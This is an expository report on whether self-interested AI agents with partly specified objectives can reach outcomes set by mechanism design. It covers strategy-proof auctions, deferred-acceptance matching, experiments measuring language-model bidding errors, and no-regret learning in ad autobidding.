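# Whether self-interested AI agents with partly specified objectives can reach a designed joint outcome

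## When a set of rules leads separate agents to a chosen outcome

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for participants who pursue their own ends. It starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it, whereas most economic theory starts from an existing institution, such as a market, and predicts its outcome. This is why Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, called it the "engineering" side of economic theory. Its usual subjects include auctions, voting procedures and contracts. The field grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's papers of the 1960s and early 1970s, and Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying its foundations.

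The theorems of mechanism design assume that participants know what they want. This is an idealisation even for people, and it is more doubtful for AI systems that bid, bargain and buy for somebody else, because their aims come from a prompt, perhaps a short conversation, and the effects of their training.

In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions in a setting where others also choose, and its *owner* is the person or firm it acts for. An agent's *type* is what it privately knows, above all its preferences. The *designer* sets the *mechanism*, which is the set of rules that turns the agents' messages or actions into an outcome and any payments. The *designed outcome* is the joint result the designer wants for each combination of preferences. In an auction of a painting, the types are the bidders' valuations, the mechanism is the bidding and payment rule, and the designed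 outcome might be that the painting goes to whoever values it most.

A designer who knew the valuations could give the painting to whoever values it most. But Maskin points out that designers usually lack this information, and that the participants who do know it have reasons to misstate it.

### An example with two consumers

In Maskin's example, an energy authority chooses one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob know which of two possible states of the world holds, but the authority does not.

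| Ranking | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks them which state it is, picks oil if both answer "1", picks gas if both answer "2", and tosses a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and picks the right fuel half the time.

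Now change only what happens when the answers disagree. If Alice says "1" and Bob says "2", the authority picks coal; if Alice says "2" and Bob says "1", it picks nuclear power. In state 1, Bob does better with "1" whatever Alice says, since he gets oil instead of coal or nuclear power instead of gas. Alice, expecting that, faces a choice between oil and nuclear power, and answers "1". In state 2 the roles swap: "2" is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers gas to nuclear power. Both tell the truth, and the authority gets the fuel it wanted without ever knowing the state. (Maskin labels the choices Top, Bottom, Left and Right, but the table of outcomes is the same.)

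### Equilibrium and honest reporting

Bob's answer in state 1 is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is at least as good as any other whatever the others do. Alice has no dominant strategy in that state. If Bob said "2", she would rather say "2" and get gas than say "1" and get coal. Her honesty depends on correctly predicting Bob's answer, and the pair of honest answers is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

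Alice and Bob know each other's rankings, but agents often know only their own type and have probabilities for everyone else's. The equilibrium concept for this case is *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each agent has a plan for what to send under each type it might have, and each plan gives the agent its highest expected payoff against the other agents' plans.

A mechanism that asks agents directly for their types is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium. If honest reporting is a dominant strategy, the mechanism is *strategy-proof*. Write θᵢ for agent i's true type, θ₋ᵢ for what the others report, f for the rule from reports to outcomes and uᵢ for agent i's payoff. Strategy-proofness then requires

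uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every agent, every true type θᵢ, every possible lie θ′ᵢ and every report by the others. The Bayesian version asks for the same inequality only on average over the others' types. Designers like strategy-proof rules because an agent facing one needs to know its own preferences and nothing else. It has no need to model its rivals.

### The revelation principle

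A designer could choose from endless mechanisms, which might include rounds of bidding, menus or deadlines. The revelation principle lets the designer search only those in which agents report their types and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

The proof starts with any mechanism that has an outcome rule g and an equilibrium in which agent i, when its type is θᵢ, sends the message mᵢ(θᵢ). A new mechanism takes each agent's reported type, computes the message an agent of that type would have sent, and applies g to those messages. If an agent of type θᵢ lies and reports θ′ᵢ, the new mechanism uses the message mᵢ(θ′ᵢ). The agent could have sent that message in the original mechanism but would not have gained by it, because mᵢ(θᵢ) was its equilibrium choice. So the agent doesn't gain by lying in the new mechanism either, and honest reporting is an equilibrium with the same outcome as before.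 The argument works for both dominant-strategy and Bayesian equilibria.

The revelation principle has two limits that matter later in this report. First, as Novikov (2026) points out in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of sixty years of the field, the proof requires each agent's message to depend only on its own type. If agents know one another's preferences and condition their messages on them, showing that they report honestly in the new mechanism requires a separate argument. Second, the principle establishes that a truthful equilibrium exists, but not whether there are others.

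### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that strategy-proofness is a demanding requirement. Suppose there is a finite set of at least three outcomes, agents may hold any strict ranking of them, and the rule f selects each outcome for some combination of rankings. Then f is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed agent always gets its favourite outcome. Under any other such rule, an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking, much as voters do when they abandon a hopeless candidate for a tolerable one who might win.

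A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting the preferences agents may have. If the options lie along a line and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite point, choosing the median of the reported favourites is strategy-proof (assuming an odd number of agents for simplicity). An agent whose favourite lies below the median can move the median only by reporting a point above the median, which pushes the result further from its favourite. Auctions restrict preferences differently. Each bidder's payoff is the value it places on what it wins minus what it pays, so the designer can use payments to offset the gain from lying. The theorem does not apply to the energy example either, since only two combinations of rankings can occur and the rule has to work only in Nash equilibrium.

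All of these escapes depend on the designer being right about what sort of preferences the participants might have.

### Three questions about one small game

Suppose two agents must each choose a format, A or B, for exchanging records. They choose at the same time. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
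| First agent: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The designed outcome is that both choose A, for a total of 4.

That outcome is an equilibrium, because an agent that leaves A while the other stays there sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Theorists call it *partial implementation* when at least one equilibrium gives the designed outcome. The revelation principle is a result of this sort, and so are many guarantees in applied mechanism design.

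The game has two equilibria besides the one where both agents choose A. In one, both choose B, and an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In the other, each agent picks A at random with probability 1/3. Against such a partner, A yields 2 × 1/3 and B yields 1 × 2/3, which are equal, so neither agent gains by changing. *Full implementation* requires every equilibrium to give the designed outcome, so this game does not achieve it. *Efficiency*, the share of the greatest possible total value that the agents achieve, is 100 percent when both choose A, 50 percent when both choose B, and 33 percent in the random equilibrium.

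How much the failure matters depends on how the designer evaluates the rules. Novikov compares the Western literature with a Russian one that V.N. Burkov began in 1969. Researchers in the Russian literature use two measures of a set of rules: its value to the designer at the best equilibrium and at the worst. Here those values are 4 and 4/3. Maskin defines implementation strictly, requiring the equilibrium outcomes to coincide with the desired ones. His best-known theorem shows that a designed outcome must satisfy a condition called monotonicity for any mechanism to achieve this in Nash equilibrium.

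Strategy-proofness does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose bidder A values the item at 10 and bidder B values it at 6. If A bids 0 and B bids 20, neither gains by changing their bid alone, because B wins and pays nothing, while A would have to pay 20 to win an item worth 10 to them. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the wrong bidder gets the item. It seems implausible because A could more safely bid 10, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how bidders behave.

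The definition of equilibrium does not establish whether agents that start elsewhere will reach the designed outcome. In the format game, an agent does better with A only if it puts more than a 1/3 chance on the other choosing A. If both agents start with less confidence than that, they choose B, see their expectations confirmed, and keep choosing B. If one starts at A and the other at B, and each chooses the best response to the other's last move, the result depends on timing. When they move at the same time, they swap choices forever and earn nothing. When they take turns, the first to move switches to the other's choice, so the order of moves determines whether they settle on A or B. Learning over many rounds does not necessarily help, because an agent that has always met B would not have done better by choosing A.

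A designer could deal with all three questions at once by charging 1.5 to any agent that chooses B, which makes A better whatever the other agent does. But the charge needed depends on the payoffs in the table, so the designer has to know something about what the agents want. If a match on B were actually worth 3 to each agent, each would still get 1.5 from it after the charge, compared with 0 from switching to A alone, and both could settle on B again.

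### What an agent's "objective" can mean

Economists usually don't ask where a person's preferences come from. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat AI the same way, arguing that an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how a brain produces choices. They interpret "AI preferences" in two ways. Taken literally, the preferences are the rewards that shaped the system in training. The phrase can also be shorthand for coherent choices, which an observer can describe as if the system were maximising something. They add that in most settings the preferences depend on the instructions, for example to "go make one million dollars". A language-model agent's objective could therefore be the instruction in its prompt, the dispositions left by training, or the preferences its choices reveal. Any of these can be a *partly specified objective*,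 one that leaves open how the agent should rank some outcomes it will meet.

An owner tells an agent to buy a used bicycle for under $200, preferably a blue one. The agent finds a blue one at $190 and a red one at $120. The instruction does not rank them, and no prompt of ordinary length would rank every pair of offers the agent might find. *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information* (2019) distinguishes agents that do not know their own full preferences from agents that know them but report only part of them to the mechanism. Delegation mixes the two cases. The owner might choose at once if shown both bicycles, but the agent cannot tell which one the owner would prefer unless the rules leave it time to ask.

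The assumption at stake is *completeness*, meaning that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). The revelation principle does not need completeness, since its proof assumes only that the original mechanism has an equilibrium. But an agent that cannot compare some of the outcomes may have no dominant strategy, meaning no message that is at least as good as every other.

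Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, analysed the second-price auction, and its version for several identical items, when bidders' preferences are incomplete. Each bidder knows only a set of values that might be theirs, and prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good under every value in the set. Say an item is worth either 5 or 10 to a bidder, and the rival bids 7. Winning gains the bidder 3 if the value is 10 and loses them 2 if it is 5. Every bid either wins or loses, so no bid is at least as good as all the others under both values, and the bidder has no dominant strategy. Asking bidders to report the whole set doesn't solve the problem. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, when the possible sets overlap enough, the reports can have almost no effect on the outcome of any mechanism with dominant strategies. One such mechanism gives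 the item to a random bidder.

In the same paper, a bidder can still rule out bids above its highest possible value or below its lowest. Suppose bidders avoid those bids, there is one item, and no bidder's range of possible values is wider than δ. The winner then bids at most δ above its true value, and the bidder with the highest value bids at most δ below its own, so the item goes to someone whose value is within 2δ of the highest. A small gap in the agents' objectives therefore does little damage to the allocation, provided they bid within their ranges.

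Dispositions from training raise a different problem, because they may not satisfy the restriction on preferences that every escape from Gibbard–Satterthwaite relies on. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, later training modifies the result in complicated ways, and Bergemann and colleagues describe the outcome as often opaque. Training may also have left the model with no settled response to the choices that a new mechanism presents. An auction's payments make truthful bidding the best strategy for a bidder that cares only about its own items and money. If training has left an agent inclined to please whoever it deals with, that guarantee no longer applies to it.

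*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats prompting as a game of cheap talk (costless messages) between a user and a system with its own objective. If an agent's objective differs from its owner's, incentive compatibility applies to the objective the agent acts on. The agent could then bid honestly in a strategy-proof auction, and the auction could still allocate the item based on a value the owner would reject.

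Lederman notes that revealed preferences are complete, while it is natural to regard preferences in the psychological sense as incomplete. Revealed preferences seem to have no gaps because an agent forced to pick between two options always picks one, but that pick may reflect the wording of the question as much as any ranking. The method comes from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumers with budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how awkward it is to apply the method to language models, with the prompt standing in for the budget and the generated text for the purchase. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats completeness and the other axioms as restrictions to test, since the architecture does not impose them.

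The assumption most open to doubt here is that each agent has one stable ranking, and current evidence on it is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used to fit it, but also reports a gap between such rankings and the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found cycles that no single ranking can explain, and often got better predictions from a mixture of several. A mixture can produce cycles even if every ranking in it is free of them. If a model follows a > b > c, b > c > a or c > a > b with equal probability, it will choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each two times in three. Such an agent might report its type under one ranking and act under another. The proof of the revelation principle doesn't cover this case, because it assumes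 that each agent has a single type throughout.

Any of these gaps also changes the answers for the format game. An agent leaves an equilibrium only for something it definitely prefers, so the fewer definite preferences it has, the more outcomes can count as equilibria, and the harder it is to make the designed outcome the only one. Suppose both owners write only "agree on a format with the other side". The owners still stand to receive the 2 and the 1 in the table, but neither agent's instructions include those numbers. If the agents have no other guidance, a match on B fully satisfies both prompts, and they would have no reason to leave it even if they could switch together.

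## Truthful auctions and school matching played by language models

Strategy-proof mechanisms should be the easiest case for AI agents because the agents don't need to model their rivals. Researchers have tested language models on two such mechanisms, the second-price auction and a procedure called deferred acceptance that assigns students to schools. Theory gives the best strategy in both, so any departure from it counts as an error.

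### The second-price auction and its generalisation

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at 10, only the highest rival bid affects their payoff, because it sets the price of winning.

Suppose that price is 7. A bid of 10 wins and gains 3. A bid of 12 still pays 7, so it gains 3 as well. A bid of 5 loses and gains 0. Now suppose the price is 13. Any bid below 13, including 10, loses and gains 0, while a bid of 15 wins and pays 3 more than the item is worth. If the price is exactly 10, winning and losing are both worth 0. These cases cover every price, and no other bid beats 10 in any of them. The argument holds whatever the rivals do or believe. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also sets it out case by case.

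The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the idea to any number of items. Each bidder reports a value for every possible allocation. The mechanism chooses the allocation x with the greatest total reported value and charges each bidder the loss that its presence causes the others. Write v̂ⱼ for bidder j's report and hᵢ for the greatest total the others could have had without bidder i. Bidder i pays hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x), so its payoff is

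vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x) − hᵢ.

Bidder i's report has no effect on hᵢ. The rest of the expression is the total that the mechanism maximises when bidder i reports honestly, so no lie can produce an allocation that bidder i likes better. With a single item, the winner displaces the second-highest bidder and pays that bidder's reported value, which is the second-price rule.

Suppose there are two items, A and B. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 10. Bidder 2 wants A and values it at 7, and bidder 3 wants B and values it at 6. The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 13. Without bidder 2, the other bidders could have had a total value of 10. They now get 6, so bidder 2 pays the difference, which is 4. By the same reasoning, bidder 3 pays 10 − 7 = 3.

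### Deferred acceptance

Schools usually can't charge for places, so a designer has to get students to rank schools honestly without using payments. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the standard method in 1962. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school may drop someone it was holding if a student with higher priority applies. The process stops when no more students are rejected.

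Here is a case with three students and one seat at each school.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Eli's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Fay's ranking | Y | X | Z |
| School X's priorities | Eli | Dana | Fay |
| School Y's priorities | Dana | Fay | Eli |

Dana and Eli apply to X, which keeps Eli. Fay applies to Y, which tentatively accepts her. Dana then applies to Y, and Y drops Fay because Dana has higher priority there. Fay then applies to X, which rejects her, and she ends up at Z.

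Dana lost nothing at Y by trying X first. Under the older "Boston" method, where every acceptance is final, Y would have given its seat to Fay before Dana applied there, so Dana would have done better to rank Y first. Deferred acceptance removes that reason to misreport. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the side that applies, but the schools have no such guarantee. Shengwu Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) that the American clearinghouse for medical graduates once used the version in which hospitals propose, and mistakenly told applicants that honesty was in their interest.

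The clearinghouse has since switched to a version in which applicants propose, and ranking honestly is now in their interest in practice. Even so, 17 percent of applicants in one survey admitted to not submitting their true ranking.

### Why a rising clock is easier than a sealed bid

An auctioneer can also run the second-price rule as a clock auction, in which the price rises from zero and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. Choosing when to leave is equivalent to choosing a bid, so in theory this is the same auction as the sealed-bid format, but people play the two differently. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel and colleagues had people play one format or the other thirty times. The price matched the second-highest value in 76 percent of the clock auctions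 and in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones.

Li explained this in 2017 with a property called *obvious strategy-proofness*. A mechanism has this property if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone. Honesty is obviously dominant if its worst possible payoff is at least as good as the best possible payoff of any alternative strategy, counting from the first point where the two strategies differ.

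Suppose an item is worth $40 to a bidder and the clock stands at $30. Leaving now gives 0 for certain, while staying with a plan to leave at $40 gives at worst 0. At $41, leaving gives 0, and staying can only lead to a loss. The bidder doesn't have to think about what the rivals might do at either price. With a sealed bid, the bidder does have to. An honest bid of $40 gives at worst 0, because it may lose, while a bid of $50 gives at best almost $40, because the rivals may have bid next to nothing. To see that $50 is a mistake, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

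Some strategy-proof rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li proves that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can all gain by misreporting together. VCG allows this in the example above. If bidders 2 and 3 both claim a value of 10, each pays 10 − 10 = 0 and both are better off. So no clock or sequence of questions can make the VCG outcome and payments obviously strategy-proof in that setting. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) treats the single-item auction as settled and the sale of several items as the open problem. Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only when the schools' priorities are similar enough.

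Obviousness may not explain the clock's whole advantage. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a "passive clock", in which people submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock play it out. The passive clock is no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed bid, yet it removes about half the gap in errors between sealed bids and a clock auction where people can see their rivals leave.

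### Four models in both formats

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether a design that helps people also helps language models. In each auction, three copies of a model bid against each other, with values drawn uniformly from whole dollar amounts between $0 and $49. In the clock auction, the price rose in steps of 50 cents and bidders could not see when rivals left, so they got no extra information. In the matching task, four students applied to four schools with one seat each. The models either submitted a complete ranking or answered a series of questions about whether a given school was their favourite of those remaining. Zhu and colleagues chose priorities for which the question format is obviously strategy-proof.

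| Model | Sealed bid, mean error | Clock, mean error | Complete ranking, school pairs in the wrong order | Question format, wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

All four models bid too low on average in the sealed format and came closer to their values in the clock format. The averages understate the sealed-bid errors because high and low bids cancel out. Claude's mean error was 50 cents, but its typical bid was about $2 away from its value, and some bids in the experiment were off by $10 to $20.

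Only the auction gives clear evidence that the question format matters. The matching results don't show whether it reduced errors, because the last two columns of the table measure different things. The rankings that Zhu and colleagues reconstructed from the answers never contradicted the true ones, but a student who gets a place after one answer has ranked no pair of schools, which counts as zero error. When the researchers scored each decision separately, they found 16 mistakes in 194 decisions for Claude and 3 in 210 for Gemma.

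The short plans that the models wrote before bidding suggest why they bid low. The most common plan was to bid a little below value "to keep a profit margin". This makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. With three bidders and values spread evenly from zero, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price auction, and twice the value in a third-price auction. GPT-4o bid 82, 88 and 88 percent of its value in the three formats. It seems to have used one rule of thumb in all three and hardly adjusted it to the payment rule.

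### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

Changing the format of an auction may be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the sealed-bid and complete-ranking tasks. The "payoff tree" laid out what happens if the bid wins and what happens if it loses, or what follows each acceptance and rejection by a school. The safety statement gave the key property of the rules directly. For the auction it read "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", and for schools it explained that a rejection only sends the application on to the next choice. These are averages over the four models:

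| Added text | Auction, bid minus value | Matching, pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Safety statement | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Plan one rejection ahead | not tested | 7.8% |
| Plan two rejections ahead | not tested | 5.1% |
| What will the others do? | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| What do the others expect you to do? | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Be averse to risk | −$4.71 | about 18.8% |

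The auction gains from the two helpful texts are each statistically significant when tested alone, but neither quite passes the usual threshold after a correction for the twenty texts that Zhu and colleagues tried in the auction.

The harmful prompts called for reasoning that a strategy-proof mechanism makes unnecessary. An honest ranking is best whatever happens after a rejection, and an honest bid is best whatever the rivals expect. A model whose reasoning misses this can change its bid because of its forecast of the rivals. Gemma's ranking errors rose from 2.6 to 14.3 percent when the prompt contained a question about what others expected of it, while questions about rivals mostly did not affect Gemini.

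One prompt asked the models to consider the worst case for each possible bid, which resembles the reasoning behind obvious strategy-proofness. The share of plans that mentioned worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids barely changed, probably because the worst case doesn't distinguish the honest bid from lower ones in a sealed auction. Someone with a value of $40 who bids $40, $30 or $10 would at worst lose and get 0. In a clock auction, comparing worst cases does identify the better choice, because the bidder is only ever choosing between leaving with 0 and staying.

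By contrast, bids improved after the safety statement, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will bid truthfully, and a designer should look at its bids instead.

The risk prompt is the most relevant to agents with partly specified objectives. It told the model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. In a second-price auction, bidding the true value is always at least as good as any other bid for a bidder who prefers more money to less, whatever its attitude to risk. The prompt therefore should not have changed the bids, but it lowered the average by another $2. When the corresponding prompt asked for a taste for risk, Claude bid an average of $8.40 above its value. An owner who adds a remark about being careful with money may get a bidder that loses auctions it should have won.

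### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues picked these four models because they could follow the rules and still made enough errors to study. An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the ordinary sealed-bid auction, the appendix models' bids were on average 3 cents away from their values, compared with $3.20 for the original four. Many of their plans contained a formal argument that honest bidding is dominant, and there was nothing left for the helpful texts to improve.

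Different wording could still lead some of these models to bid untruthfully. One version of the rules described the same auction as having a "price to win", set by the highest bid among the other players. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 5's errors came from plans that correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which was the wrong auction. That equilibrium bid is a third below the bidder's value, or about $8 below on average here. So the stronger models had largely stopped making mistakes when they understood the rule, but two of them could still misread it.

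### How the models compare with people

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five models with people in published experiments. They reconstructed the human bids from summary statistics, so the human errors are approximate. In second-price auctions, the average error as a share of the average correct bid was about 5.6 percent for people, 8.7 percent for GPT-4o, 9.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.0 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2 percent for GPT-5-mini and 55 percent for the small model Llama-3-8B.

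The models and people also tend to err in opposite directions. In the human experiment behind this comparison, 67 percent of bids were above value and 6 percent below. About four in five of GPT-4o's errors were bids below value, as were all of Gemini's. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only one of the five models whose errors were mostly bids above value, as people's are. Because the second-highest bid sets the price in this auction, human mistakes tend to raise the seller's revenue, while most of the models' mistakes would lower it.

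Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones and, where there were enough data, smaller errors in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. But the clock format can hinder a stronger model. GPT-5-mini never finished a clock auction. It stated the dominant strategy at the start and did not go through the price steps, so it recorded no bids.

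Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran matching markets with five language-model agents on each side. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported truthfully substantially more often than people did in a comparable experiment, where the rate was 45 to 55 percent. But their honesty did not consistently follow the incentives. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof method in which students in effect swap their priorities, did not always produce more honest reports than a modified form of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof.

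The agents may report honestly because of a general disposition, whatever the rules reward. This disposition would help the designer of a strategy-proof mechanism, though the designer could not count on it persisting under a new prompt or a new model. It would hurt an owner whose agent enters a market where honest reports lead to worse outcomes.

### Efficient outcomes from untruthful bids

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran the same sealed-bid auction thirty times with each of two Llama models. The bidders valued the item at about 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid ranged from 75 to 100 and exactly matched the bidder's value once.

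The outcome was still efficient because the values were far apart. A bid of 75 beats a rival who values the item at 65 and bids about that much, but against a rival who values it at 80, the same bid could have given the item to the wrong agent. The test covers only two models from one family, but it shows that a designer who monitors only outcomes could miss a complete difference in truthfulness.

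The gap between the two highest values usually shrinks as the number of bidders grows. With three values drawn uniformly between $0 and $49, as in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, the gap averages about $12, so an error of $3 will often leave the winner unchanged. With twenty bidders, the gap averages about $2.30, and the same error could easily change the winner. A test with few bidders can therefore make a mechanism look more robust than it would be in a crowded market.

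Bidding errors distort prices more easily than allocations. If every bidder in a second-price auction bids 12 percent below their true value, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the seller's revenue falls by 12 percent. In VCG, one bidder's error can also change what others pay. If bidder 1 in the two-item example reports a value of 8 for the pair instead of the true 10, the allocation stays the same, but the other two bidders' payments drop from 4 and 3 to 2 and 1. Similarly, in deferred acceptance, one student's misreport can set off a chain of rejections that moves other students to different schools.

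Strategy-proofness gives an individual owner a more reliable guarantee than it gives the designer. Bidding truthfully is optimal against any set of rival bids, including foolish ones, so an owner whose agent does so need not worry about how well the other agents play. The designer's goal of an efficient outcome also requires the agents to actually be truthful, and whether they are depends on the model, the format and the wording of the rules.

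All of these experiments also gave the agents exact values or complete rankings, which an agent shopping for its owner often lacks. The owner may not have decided how much an item is worth to them, or may gain by misstating that value to the agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) finds that owners can gain this way when their bidding agents operate under a cap.

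## Bidding agents that learn on behalf of their owners

Automated bidding is now the prevalent way to manage online ad campaigns, according to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026). Each search or page view can trigger an auction for the ad space beside it, and there are too many auctions for anyone to bid by hand in all of them. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that advertisers typically enter a budget to spend on as many clicks as possible, a limit on the average cost of a sale, or a target for the value they get per dollar. Software called an autobidder converts these instructions into a bid for each auction.

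Many such agents adjust their bids based on past results, without reasoning about the rules. The auction designer therefore needs to know what outcomes these adjustments produce, and owners need to know whether to tell their own agents the truth.

### No-regret learning

Suppose agent i has taken part in T auctions. Its *regret* is the extra payoff it would have earned from the best single fixed bid, if its rivals had bid exactly as they did. Write bᵢᵗ for its bid in auction t and b₋ᵢᵗ for the rivals' bids. Then

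Rᵢ = max_b Σₜ [uᵢ(b, b₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(bᵢᵗ, b₋ᵢᵗ)].

A *no-regret* agent is one whose average regret, Rᵢ/T, goes to zero as T grows. Regret is calculated with the rivals' bids held fixed, so it doesn't account for how the rivals would have reacted to a different bid.

One no-regret algorithm is *multiplicative weights*. The agent starts by giving every possible bid a weight of 1 and picks bids at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each auction, it multiplies each bid's weight by e^(ηu), where u is the payoff that bid would have earned and η is a small step size. Suppose an item is worth 10 to the agent and the rival bids 6 in a second-price auction. Whole-number bids from 7 to 10 would have earned 4, so with η = 0.1 their weights rise by 49 percent, while bids below 6 would have earned nothing and keep the same weights. With a suitable step size, total regret grows no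 faster than the square root of T, whatever the rivals do.

If every agent has no regret, no agent could have done better against the long-run record of bids by always making one fixed bid. A distribution of joint play with this property is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents randomise independently.

A *correlated equilibrium* lies between the two. A mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying any instruction it might receive. In the format game from the first section, the mediator could toss a coin and tell both agents "A" or both "B", and each would obey because the other does. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by committing to a fixed action before it hears its instruction, instead of obeying.

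The difference can cost a seller a lot of money. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives the example of a first-price auction between two bidders who both value the item at 1. They always bid the same amount as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 in a quarter of the auctions each, and a coin toss breaks the ties. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per auction. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win half the auctions at a profit of about 0.54, for an average of 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better, so neither bidder has any regret. The average price is about 0.46, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it would be close to 1. The pattern is not a correlated equilibrium, because a bidder who knew that both were about to bid 0 would bid slightly more and take the item.

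So a designer cannot predict revenue from the no-regret property alone. Also, only some algorithms have this property. Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large ad auctions in which bids are largely consistent with it, but a language model prompted to bid is not guaranteed to have it.

### Limits on learning a Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no *uncoupled* learning rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Bidding agents' rules are usually uncoupled because their rivals' values are private.

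In one example, three players sit in a circle, and each chooses left or right and wants to differ from the next player. Player 3 earns *a* for choosing left when player 1 chooses right, and 1 for choosing right when player 1 chooses left. The other two players have the same kind of payoffs, with *a* = 1. In the only equilibrium, each player is indifferent between left and right, and player 3 is indifferent only if player 1 chooses left with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). Player 1's equilibrium behaviour therefore depends on player 3's *a*, which player 1 cannot see.

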